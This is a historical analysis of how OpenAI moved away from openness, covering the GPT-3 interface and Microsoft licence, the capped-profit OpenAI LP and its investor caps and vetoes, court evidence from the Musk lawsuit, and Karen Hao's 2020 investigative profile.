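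*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Irene Solaiman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the GPT-2 release, recommended staged release and research partnerships for future models, but OpenAI handled its next language model, GPT-3, differently.

### GPT-3 and the name

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and this time OpenAI published no version for download. In June it announced an interface that let approved programmers send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive a continuation. Access was free during a trial period, but OpenAI intended to charge for it later.

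OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an interface instead of releasing the model. A product would help pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. Only the last resembles its argument for withholding GPT-2. OpenAI had promised on its old mission page not to keep information private for private benefit, and it was now citing revenue as one reason for keeping a model to itself, though it could answer that the money served the mission.

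Most of the excitement that summer was about what GPT-3 could write. In July MIT Technology Review published *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, which begins with a developer's remark that using GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future". The reporter noted early in the article that OpenAI was "drip-feeding" the software to selected people and planned a commercial product for later that year.

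The reaction changed on 22 September, when Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still use the interface, but only Microsoft would have access to the underlying model to build on and alter it. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that a laboratory meant to benefit humanity was now benefiting one of the world's richest companies. Musk wrote on Twitter that the deal seemed "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

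A Twitter user had made the joke before the licence, telling Clark on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2 that the company might as well call itself "AIGatekeeper". The Next Web had reprinted the remark.

### GPT-2 in later accounts

The view that GPT-2 marked the end of OpenAI's openness dates from 2019. Within weeks of the model's announcement, Zhang wrote that he hoped 2019 would not be the turning point from an open field to a closed one. Hindsight has made this view seem more certain, but OpenAI published GPT-2 in full that November, which counts against it.

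Some writers date the end of OpenAI's openness much later. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, chose March 2023, when OpenAI published a 98-page paper on GPT-4 without describing the model's size, training data or methods. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's weights for nine months. It withheld GPT-3's weights too, but published a detailed account of how it had built the model. With GPT-4 it withheld both, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Schmidt's date is the best of the three if openness means publishing research, but 2020 is better if it means giving outsiders the trained model. GPT-2 was the first major exception to that openness, and OpenAI had publicly predicted such exceptions since at least the Charter.

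The charge that GPT-2 was a marketing device also dates from the first week, when Anandkumar made it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *OpenAI*, a set of satirical verses he wrote after the 2020 profile, mocks the "puerile pretense" that the model was "too great to release". In 2026 an opinion writer for the student newspaper RubicOnline used GPT-2 to cast doubt on Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model, arguing that calling a product too dangerous to release makes a company more attractive to customers. The writer adds that "GPT-2 was going to end the internet". This substitutes the headlines of 2019 for OpenAI's announcement, in which the company predicted nothing of the kind and wrote that it was unsure of its decision. GPT-2 looks harmless beside the models of 2026, but that is not evidence about whether OpenAI's staff were sincere in February 2019.

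Shevlane interviewed OpenAI's staff before ChatGPT existed. One of them, Cameron, told him that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing", meant to show that a laboratory could depart from the default of publishing everything. OpenAI had said nearly as much in its announcement, where it hoped the experiment would serve as a case study. Cameron also described a motive that OpenAI had not made public. In January 2019 Google researchers had written that a related system might soon generate "realistic, long articles". Cameron expected Google to play down the risks, and he and his colleagues concluded that they "should try and frame this".

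The critics were therefore right that OpenAI set out to shape the coverage, but that does not make the concern about misuse a pretext. Cameron remembered colleagues urging him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018, several months before there was any publicity to gain. His account deserves some caution because he was defending his own decision, a year or more later and under a pseudonym, though he also admitted to tactics that reflected badly on OpenAI.

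Researchers who write about publishing AI models tend to treat GPT-2's release as an early safety norm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, described the small first release as an attempt "to buy time" for testing and preparation. After ChatGPT came out, Solaiman used GPT-2 as her example of gradual release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and acknowledged that it had "sparked debate". Her description closely matches the one she and her colleagues gave in 2019, so ChatGPT does not seem to have changed it.

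Eckersley and Huyen argued for setting a precedent in 2019, when it was too early to know whether other laboratories would follow it. Shevlane later found evidence that some did. Besides the startups, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had each quietly decided not to release certain models because of the risks. According to Cameron, Nvidia held back a model larger than GPT-2 mainly to avoid bad publicity. If he is right, the headlines that misquoted OpenAI also helped persuade Nvidia to follow its example.

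### Inferring motives from a release

Reporters in 2019 could establish what OpenAI had withheld, who had tried it early and what reason the company gave. These facts don't show why OpenAI withheld the files, because it might have done so out of fear, for publicity or to protect a future product. Synced (2019) quoted a software engineer, Brian Baliat, who thought OpenAI's new for-profit arm explained the decision: "I now see why you didn't release the fully trained model".

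OpenAI's later conduct is a better test of Baliat's theory, though an imperfect one. OpenAI released the full model, which counts against the theory because a company guarding a product would have kept it. But by then anyone could download a close equivalent, so OpenAI gave up very little by releasing it. The 2020 interface doesn't prove the theory, because OpenAI may have discovered only later that people would pay for a language model.

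In February 2019, it would have been more useful to ask what would persuade OpenAI to release the full GPT-2 model, and when. Zhang came close when he called for a specific date. OpenAI gave no timetable until August, when it said "in a few months" and added that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could still change the plan.

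## Business reporting on the capped-profit company and Microsoft

On 11 March 2019, while still holding back the full GPT-2, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). It said it would need to spend "billions of dollars in upcoming years" on computing, supercomputers and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while serving its mission.

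OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners own stakes but do not manage it. The general partner was OpenAI Nonprofit, the original charity, and the limited partners were investors and employees. The company employed about 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff. The nonprofit controlled the company and kept some educational programmes and policy projects.

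### How OpenAI LP worked

The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first legal duty was to the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI put this warning in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including every decision about paying investors.

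OpenAI chose its investors privately and negotiated with each of them. In the announcement, it named Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, "among others". Employees would receive equity much as they would at a startup.

The cap limited how much each partner could receive. For the first round of investors, it was 100 times the money they had put in. TechCrunch gave the example that day of an investor who put in $10 million and would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, so it would get $500 million if that stake earned $1.5 billion and nothing if it earned $800 million.

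The cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round. OpenAI wrote that it negotiated the cap in advance with each partner and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds as it made progress and the risk shrank.

A court exhibit from the 2026 trial shows how the rule applied to one investor. The University of Michigan invested $20 million, and The EDU Ledger reports that its stake had a "target redemption value" of $2 billion, 100 times as much. The Next Web lists other early investors from the same exhibit, including Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation with $50 million each, and a Y Combinator fund with $10 million. At 100 times, the Y Combinator fund could have received up to $1 billion, the same sum as in TechCrunch's example.

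OpenAI also promised that its daily work would not change. It would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI.

OpenAI's announcement, as it appears today, lists Shivon Zilis, who had carried messages between Musk and the other founders, among the nonprofit's directors. A footnote dates the list to 11 March 2019, but TechCrunch printed the same list that day with Sue Yoon in place of Zilis. TechCrunch's version is probably the original, since its reporter had no reason to invent Yoon, while OpenAI could have updated the page later. The difference matters because today's version suggests that a close associate of Musk sat on the board when it created the company.

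### March 2019: "limited in name only"

TechCrunch's reporter doubted that the cap limited profits much, and wrote that some people saw the structure as "limited" in name only. The reporter suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 would have allowed huge returns without making profits look unlimited, and compared OpenAI's promise of vast future value to an offer of great terms on Martian real estate.

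The article also quoted the 2015 announcement, in which the founders said they would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The reporter pointed out that AI research was expensive then too, though perhaps less so, but accepted that a nonprofit would struggle to outspend the biggest technology companies. The article also cited a comment Sutskever had just posted on Reddit, saying that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge without "massively increasing our compute investment".

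OpenAI's defence of the cap depended on AGI. The company wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff, and that the nonprofit would own the rest. Readers who thought AGI was a fantasy therefore saw no practical limit on the company's profit, while those who thought AGI was near saw a cap that reserved most of an enormous fortune for the public.

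The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan described two opposing reactions to OpenAI LP the next day in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. He kept the post mostly to himself at first because "lots of people were yelling", and published it later with some edits and a few marked notes. One group felt betrayed because they had valued OpenAI as a laboratory free from business pressures. They asked what would stop the company from raising its cap on investors' returns from 100 times their investment to 1,000 times, or stop directors with financial stakes from taking over the board's decisions. The other group thought AGI had at least a 5 per cent chance of arriving soon, and saw a for-profit company as a necessary evil if OpenAI was to have any influence over it.

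Irpan thought OpenAI's defenders kept explaining its reasoning to critics who already understood it but didn't think OpenAI believed it. He linked the critics' distrust to the recent quarrel over GPT-2. He noticed that current and former employees were cautiously supporting the change on Twitter, and warned that people with other views might be keeping quiet. He mildly approved of the change himself, although he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10 per cent.

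Writers outside AI research were harsher. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine for people who run charities, called the new entity "chimerical" and accused OpenAI of switching sectors "willy-nilly". Vice acknowledged that it wasn't clear how the structure would affect researchers' daily work, but concluded that nobody had ever been able to rely on venture capitalists to better humanity. Changelog, a site for software developers, relayed the complaint that OpenAI was treating money as the only barrier to AGI.

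### July 2019: Microsoft's billion

On 22 July, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider. Brockman, who wrote the post, said that the obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, but that this would change OpenAI's focus. Instead, OpenAI would license some of its pre-AGI technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. This ended OpenAI's plan, then 19 weeks old, to leave the question of returns until after AGI.

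Brockman did not say how much of the company Microsoft would own or what its cap was. In a joint press release, Microsoft (2019) described a partnership founded on "shared values of trustworthiness and empowerment".

Bass (2019) reported the deal for Bloomberg that day in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*. The headline was out of date, since Musk had left the board 17 months earlier, but Bass shrewdly noted in the first sentence that Microsoft was gaining "a prominent cloud-computing customer".

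Jeremy Kahn (2019) gave the fullest account two days later in Fortune, in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. He compared the deal with the founding announcement and pointed out that Microsoft, already one of the world's richest companies, might become much richer. He also noted that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as payment for cloud computing.

The main critic Kahn quoted was Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley. Recht said that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were forming a nonprofit for the good of mankind was fooling themselves, and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project". He was also puzzled about what Microsoft wanted from it, since Microsoft already had a highly respected research lab.

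Brockman answered Kahn's questions by email. He wrote that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the company and had a right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not yet used. He saw no contradiction with OpenAI's founding ideals, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. OpenAI told Kahn that the cap of 100 times the investment did not apply to Microsoft, which was not part of the first round, but declined to give Microsoft's actual cap.

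### What happened to the board seat

The right to a board seat is the most surprising detail in Kahn's article, and later writers left it out. When the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023 without consulting Microsoft, Fortune (2023) explained the surprise by saying that investors in OpenAI, unlike those in ordinary companies, had neither board seats nor governance rights. Later that month, PYMNTS's *Reports* cited anonymous sources who said the new board did not plan to give Microsoft a seat.

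Microsoft then pressed for a nonvoting observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Microsoft executive Michael Wetter later testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, quoted him in early 2026 after reviewing more than 200 court documents. Its long account doesn't mention the right that Brockman described.

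These reports fit Brockman's statement that Microsoft had not used its right to a board seat, but they don't show whether it had one. Microsoft would hardly have needed to press for an observer seat if it had a right to a full one. It may have given up the right when the two companies renegotiated in 2021 or 2023, or Brockman may have described a term loosely. Kahn's report deserves more weight than later writers' silence about the right, because it included an answer from OpenAI's chairman two days after the deal.

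Musk's side claimed that Microsoft had been represented on OpenAI's board all along. The Fortune (2025) report on a ruling in his lawsuit relays his claim that Hoffman and a Microsoft employee had sat on the board. Hoffman was a director of both organisations in 2019, but he had backed OpenAI since 2015 and his foundation had invested before Microsoft did, so he had his own reasons to be on OpenAI's board. Kahn's article introduces him as a co-founder of LinkedIn and OpenAI but leaves out that he was a director of Microsoft. His directorship was public, and Kahn should have asked about the conflict of interest.

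### The terms that came out in court

Microsoft could veto certain major decisions at OpenAI, which gave it more power than a single board seat would have. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed more than half of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent.

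The percentage also implies a small first round. If $1 billion was 85 per cent of the total, everyone else together had put in about $176 million.

These rights qualify what OpenAI had said in March, when it presented the nonprofit's board as in control. It had also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a dangerous race to build AGI. Under the terms GeekWire describes, Microsoft could block such a merger. The veto was a governance right, although it didn't give Microsoft control, since Microsoft couldn't order OpenAI to do anything. Fortune was therefore wrong to say in 2023 that investors had no governance rights, and the paper's own 2019 story gave readers a better idea of Microsoft's position.

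Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, shared TechCrunch's opinion of the cap. Eight days before the announcement, she wrote to colleagues that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", but said it was Altman's decision. She expected more money from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, than from any return on the investment. Bass identified this benefit in the first sentence of her story.

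Hood's comparison makes sense given a figure that emerged later. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous online summary of the court filings, gives Microsoft's cap on the first $1 billion as $20 billion, or 20 times the investment. Few public companies are worth $20 billion. Twenty times was also one of the two multiples TechCrunch had suggested in March would be enough to attract investors. Microsoft accepted it four months later, but unlike the University of Michigan, it was also getting a licence and a large cloud customer.

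### Did OpenAI need investors?

OpenAI said in 2019 that computing and staff would cost more than donors could provide. Altman told Wired that year that the sum needed was "much more gigantic than I originally thought". Later documents support this forecast. For *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) obtained projections for 2022 of $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other expenses. OpenAI expected to spend about four times as much in that one year as the nonprofit had received in cash from all its donors since 2015.

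The 2022 figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because an organisation with investors' money will spend it. They do not show how much a laboratory funded by donations would have needed. What happened when OpenAI sought help on charitable terms is more useful evidence.

In 2016 Microsoft agreed to give OpenAI computing worth $50 million over three years. The next summer Musk and Altman asked for far more, 10,000 servers to train the Dota 2 program, and offered publicity in return. GeekWire quotes Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, who told chief executive Satya Nadella that the cost made the idea "a non-starter" and that he would not "take a complete bath to do it". By January 2018 OpenAI's contact at Microsoft could hardly find anyone there to sponsor an expanded deal. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated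 GPUs".

Eighteen months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion. Channels TV (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers planned to use the January 2018 emails at the trial to argue that Microsoft invested only once a profit seemed possible. They meant this as an accusation, but it also supports OpenAI's claim that it could not raise such sums through donations.

More had changed than the prospect of profit. In June 2019 Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood as the reason he wanted the deal. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had also come to think OpenAI's language models more promising than other approaches, while Gates would have preferred Microsoft to do the work itself. Nothing made public shows that anyone proposed having Microsoft pay for access to OpenAI's models without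 owning any of the company, though Microsoft might have agreed to this.

Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, told Fortune seven years after he invested that Musk had balked at paying $1 billion he had pledged, had insisted on control and had held Altman's team "hostage", so Altman went looking for a rescuer (Lazarus, 2026, *OpenAI's original VC bet*). Khosla put in $50 million, twice as much as any first investment he had made in 40 years. He also sent his investors a letter of apology, admitting that the deal looked "foolhardy" and that he was "doing it anyway".

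The apology letter is the best part of this account, if Khosla remembers it correctly, because it suggests that a cap of 100 times the investment did not look generous to a venture capitalist in 2019. The rest needs more caution, because Khosla is an investor in OpenAI and his version of Musk's conduct closely follows the company's. OpenAI (2025) likewise told the court that Musk had "pledged $1 billion in donations", although the public pledge of 2015 came from nine backers together.

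Khosla's sequence of events is also too simple. The founders wanted a company before Musk cut off his funding, so his decision did not give them the idea. Khosla invested in OpenAI LP, but Fortune describes OpenAI as a nonprofit when he invested and his stake as 5 per cent of the company. Those descriptions conflict, because nobody can buy part of a nonprofit. A cap of 100 times his investment would have limited his return to $5 billion.

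### Necessity, an earlier plan or a broken promise

Fortune (2025) gave almost the same explanation as OpenAI had in 2019, that Microsoft and other backers would not donate billions, so OpenAI created an entity in which they could invest. A shortage of money explains why OpenAI took investors, but not why it withheld Microsoft's cap from the public or gave Microsoft a veto over mergers. OpenAI also wanted to give its staff equity, as it said in March 2019. In 2023 the combined cap for employees and the smaller investors was $150 billion, well above Microsoft's, so computing bills were only part of the reason for the new structure.

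A second view, that OpenAI's leaders had planned the company well before they announced it, is correct, and they did not hide this. Jack Clark of OpenAI told TechCrunch on the day of the announcement that "we've been talking to everyone involved for more than a year about this". Later writers used emails from 2017 to show that the for-profit was an old idea. The emails were new evidence about its origin, but TechCrunch's readers already knew that it dated from early 2018 at the latest.

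Clark's "everyone involved" may not have included all the donors. In March 2018, a few weeks after OpenAI publicly thanked its latest donors, Scott learned of its plans for a commercial arm. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" he wrote to Nadella and others. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather researchers for an open effort so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott's email is the most valuable new document on this question because he wrote it a year before the announcement and had nothing to gain from Musk's lawsuit. It shows what an informed outsider assumed about the donors, but not what OpenAI had told them.

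Recht holds a stronger form of this view, that the founders were never sincere about the nonprofit. Anyone who believes this has to explain why they spent so much of 2017 arguing over whether to give it up. Their messages from that summer suggest that they changed their minds. An early plan would also fit OpenAI's own explanation, since people who foresaw the costs would naturally have planned for them.

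Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put the third view to the jury in his opening statement, saying that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, "stole a charity", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The charge has some basis in fact. According to Ithildin's summary of a January 2026 court order, the nonprofit transferred substantially all of its intellectual property and employees to OpenAI LP. In return it kept control of the company and an unlimited claim on profits above the caps. Whether that was a fair exchange depends on how likely OpenAI was to earn profits above the caps, which nobody could estimate in 2019.

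Musk conceded at the trial that he had not opposed the capped-profit proposal at first and had not read it closely, according to The Verge's *We’re still talking about whether Musk read the term sheet*. His failure to object is odd if the new company plainly broke a promise. His wealth manager, Jared Birchall, had read the term sheet. In a message to Zilis, which Lopatto (2026) posted while covering the trial for The Verge, Birchall called it "pretty plain vanilla" and said he was not sure it matched the story of a noble cause pursued without regard to money. Birchall had therefore recognised the tension that TechCrunch would write about. Quartz (2026) reported that Musk said he knew of early talks about a for-profit but that Altman had reassured him.

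In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT existed, Altman sent Microsoft plans for a new OpenAI structure. One aim, as quoted by Ithildin, was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". (An American charity can lose its tax exemption if it serves private interests.) Control by the nonprofit had been the main safeguard in the 2019 announcement, so the plan is a problem for OpenAI's defenders too, although it doesn't prove that anyone was insincere in 2019.

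The evidence best supports a combination of the first two views. OpenAI needed far more money than donors had given, and its leaders had been planning for this since 2017. They told the truth about the cost in March 2019, but said little about how long they had been planning until TechCrunch asked. Whether they broke a promise depends on what they had told each donor.

### From a cap of 100 to ordinary shares

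The multiples fell in later rounds, as OpenAI had predicted, but the dollar limits grew because the investments were much larger. The Microsoft figures below come from Ithildin's summary, and the Michigan figures from The EDU Ledger.

| Investor | Date | Amount invested | Cap on return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Before Microsoft's investment | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
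| Microsoft | July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft | March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft | January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

The yearly increase made the last cap much looser, because a sum growing at 20 per cent a year doubles in less than four years. Irpan's critics had asked in 2019 what would stop OpenAI from raising the multiple later, and the 2023 terms raised it automatically.

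The three Microsoft caps add up to $92 billion, the figure in documents that Kahn described in January 2023. The documents also show how OpenAI would have divided its profits. Once the first investors had recovered their money, Microsoft would take 75 per cent until it had recouped its $13 billion, then 49 per cent until it reached $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also take 49 per cent, up to $150 billion. That left 2 per cent for the nonprofit until OpenAI, which expected revenue of less than $30 million in 2022, had earned roughly $200 billion in profit.

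OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would end its capped-profit structure. Altman told employees the following May that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. But if competition had made enormous profits unlikely, the caps would have cost investors little, and OpenAI would have had little reason to remove them.

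The change needed Microsoft's approval under rights it obtained in 2019. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft had approved it, and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent, then worth about $135 billion. The caps on its returns had totalled $92 billion before the yearly increases began. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the caps and became a large shareholder.

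Reporters disagreed about who controlled the company afterwards. Fortune (2025) wrote that the new corporation would "remain controlled by the nonprofit", while GeekWire called the foundation a minority shareholder "in the company it had once controlled". Fortune's description is better, because a minority shareholder can still control a company if it has the right to appoint the directors, as the foundation does.

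Later writers mostly left out the size of the cap. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes the 2019 company as one "with a capped return for investors". The phrase is correct, but a reader cannot tell whether the limit was 6 times or 100, which determines whether the cap was a serious restraint. The 2026 Fortune article about Khosla does not mention a cap.

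Other writers described the profit cap as a goal. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* presented the $92 billion as a target in Microsoft's planning documents "disclosed Monday in court". Fortune had reported the same sum more than three years earlier as the point at which Microsoft's share of the profits would end. The confusion probably comes from the contracts' term for each cap, "target redemption amount". The EDU Ledger likewise described Michigan's $2 billion as a possible windfall, though it was the most the university could have received under rules that OpenAI had since replaced.

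In 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to a separate cap, which limits the total revenue OpenAI would share with Microsoft to $38 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. This cap applies to what OpenAI pays out of its sales and is unrelated to the return on Microsoft's shares.

### What business reporters could not see

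Business reporters in 2019 did better than the journalists who had covered the $1 billion pledge. They published the capped-profit structure the day it was announced, compared it with the founders' own words and found independent critics. Kahn also asked how much Microsoft owned and what its cap was. OpenAI refused to disclose the cap, from which readers could infer that the multiple of 100 did not apply to Microsoft, the largest investor.

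He could not have found out much more. A private partnership does not have to publish its contracts, and neither company chose to disclose the veto, the $20 billion cap or Microsoft's option to invest a second billion. A Gizmodo writer who had covered OpenAI before the lawsuit wrote in 2026 that its transformation had been "puzzling to watch", and that the court documents gave only "a tiny window" into what was happening inside Microsoft.

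The next investment was even harder to report on because neither company announced it. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", and the companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion the following month. The public learned of it in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

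## The investigative profile of February 2020

*MIT Technology Review* published Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, on 17 February 2020. Hao (2020) had access that business reporters lacked, and drew on three days at the office, internal documents and conversations with staff without the company's approval. She concluded that OpenAI no longer lived up to its public ideals of "transparency, openness, and collaboration", and that competition and a growing need for money had weakened those ideals.

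### How Hao got in

Hao first proposed the profile to Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), she recalls emailing him late one night because so much had changed at OpenAI in a few months. Clark referred her to the head of communications, who said OpenAI was ready to reintroduce itself to the public. Hao arrived at OpenAI on 7 August 2019, about two weeks after Microsoft announced its investment.

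OpenAI let Hao interview its leaders, sit in on a meeting and eat one lunch with the staff. Afterwards she began contacting employees on her own. The head of communications told her to send every request through the press office. She refused because she thought this would make the answers less trustworthy. Employees were then told to report any contact from her. In a message on the internal chat, Clark praised colleagues for keeping quiet while a reporter was "sniffing around". Hao included all of this in the profile.

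She conducted nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. Many of the insiders asked her not to name them because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation. She did not say how many of the interviews were with employees of OpenAI, which then had about 120.

In 2025 Hao said in PBS's *New book Empire of AI investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT* that she was "the first journalist to ever profile OpenAI". That claim is too strong, since Wired had published a long article about the lab in April 2016. But Wired relied mostly on founders and researchers speaking on the record, and Hao seems to have been the first reporter to compare their account with what staff said anonymously.

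### Secrecy and the public image

Hao's most detailed example of secrecy was a project by a team called Foresight, which was testing how much existing AI methods improved with more data and computing power. According to Hao, OpenAI kept the results from the public for about six months because its leaders considered them its main competitive advantage. It told employees and interns not to reveal them, and those who left signed nondisclosure agreements. The team posted a paper in January 2020 without the usual publicity. Other researchers had published similar results a few months earlier.

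A spokesperson answered Hao by citing the Charter's passage on publishing less and said the lab reviewed each release for information that might be hazardous. This was a good answer to a complaint about dangerous research, but Hao's sources had described a commercial reason for secrecy, which OpenAI had ruled out on its old mission page. OpenAI could reply that staying ahead served the mission, but the same reasoning could justify hiding almost anything.

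At the meeting she attended, Hao saw firsthand how OpenAI managed its image. The policy team was preparing a follow-up to the announcement of GPT-2. One researcher, Miles Brundage, approved of a passage as part of the "success-story framing" and suggested how the section should begin. Hao also quoted an internal document on winning over machine-learning researchers, many of whom distrusted OpenAI's publicity. According to the document, OpenAI had to become the most trusted source on AGI if it wanted to influence governments, so it needed to treat other researchers as an audience for its communications and antagonise them only on purpose.

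Most organisations that want political influence have a plan like this, and the policy team was discussing how to present a decision it had already defended in public. The document shows that OpenAI cared about its reputation, which is a weaker charge than making false public statements. Hao's other examples, such as blog posts produced entirely in-house, are weaker still. OpenAI had also started a documentary to rival a film about DeepMind's Go program, then handed it to an independent production that Brockman and his wife were partly financing. Hao disclosed that she had agreed to appear in it, unpaid, to explain the technology.

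### Money, rivals and the Charter

Hao had named sources for her account of the money. Brockman told her that in early 2017 the leadership had begun drafting a plan for reaching AGI and realised that a nonprofit could not pay for it. The computing power behind the field's leading results was doubling every 3.4 months, and OpenAI needed enough capital to keep up "in order to stay relevant". OpenAI had already published its estimate of this trend in 2018, but Brockman's date was new. It put the decision about a year earlier than Clark had implied in 2019, when he told TechCrunch that talks had lasted "more than a year".

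Hao argued that OpenAI had chosen this pressure. She compared it with the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. OpenAI had no such donor, but it needed billions mainly because it wanted to reach AGI before anyone else. She also obtained Altman's plans for 2020, which he had shared privately with the staff. According to her summary, he told them that the lab had to make money to do research, not the other way around.

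According to Hao, OpenAI's leaders wrote the Charter with the future company in mind, although most employees didn't know this when it was published in April 2018. In it, OpenAI promised to avoid unduly concentrating power but said it expected to need "substantial resources". Brockman told her he had wanted principles that would survive a change in the lab's structure.

Over lunch, Brockman recited the Charter "like scripture", using it to answer questions about safety, competition and the distribution of wealth. By then the document also affected salaries. Hao had seen a spreadsheet of what OpenAI expected at each level of seniority, with a column for culture next to those for engineering and research. Staff at level 3 had to "understand and internalize" the Charter, and those at level 7 had to hold others to it.

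In the introduction to the profile, Hao called the Charter "so sacred that employees' pay is tied to how well they adhere to it". The spreadsheet supports a milder claim, that adherence was one of several criteria for an employee's level, which affected pay. Many companies assess staff on their values. *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World*, a post on the programmers' discussion site Slashdot, reproduced Hao's stronger sentence, as did several other summaries.

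Hao described employees who worked long hours, went to the same parties and treated AI research as an identity. Brockman had married in the office the previous November, with a robot hand as ring bearer. Every year the staff voted on when AGI would arrive, and half of them thought it likely within 15 years. This estimate could seem zealous in 2020, when many experts doubted that AGI was possible at all, but it looks much less eccentric after the progress since then. Hao called the vote "mostly" a fun way to bond, so it is weak evidence of what the staff seriously expected.

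### The secret project

Hao also reported that OpenAI had started a secret project and had barred interns from the company meeting where it announced the work. Her sources described the project as a system trained on "images, text, and other data" with enormous computing power, the culmination of the lab's first four years. A small team had begun the work, and OpenAI expected other teams to join later. People familiar with the plan said the leaders thought it was the most promising way to reach AGI.

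Dario Amodei, the research director, gave her a public version of the same strategy. He compared OpenAI's research to an investor's portfolio of bets, which would gradually combine into one direction as some did better than others. He admitted that even people at the lab had been sceptical about training a program on language alone until GPT-2 showed promise.

Two months after the profile appeared, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?* Ninety people took part, and their combined forecast was June 2021. The site resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in May 2022.

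In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, which was trained on text alone, and in January 2021 it announced DALL-E and CLIP, which combined text with images. Either of these could have grown out of the project, but neither closely matches a single system that was to absorb the rest of the lab's work. Hao's sources correctly described the direction of OpenAI's research, but it is still unknown whether the project ever became what they expected.

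### Who was in the room

Amodei told Hao that he hired safety researchers whose ideas differed from his own, because variety was the only way to catch every problem. She was not persuaded that OpenAI's staff was very diverse. At her one lunch with them, she sat at the most diverse table and found that everyone there worked for Musk's company Neuralink, which shared the dining room. OpenAI told her that a quarter of its employees were women or nonbinary. Hao acknowledged that the whole field lacked diversity.

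She connected this to a question she had put to Brockman about ethics. He replied by asking "How exactly do you bake ethics in" and said that trying to include everything from the beginning was unlikely to succeed. Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* took him to mean that OpenAI could add ethics later. OpenAI objected to this reading, and at its request *MIT Technology Review* added a note explaining that Brockman thought nobody could *solve* ethical questions at the start, not that nobody could address them.

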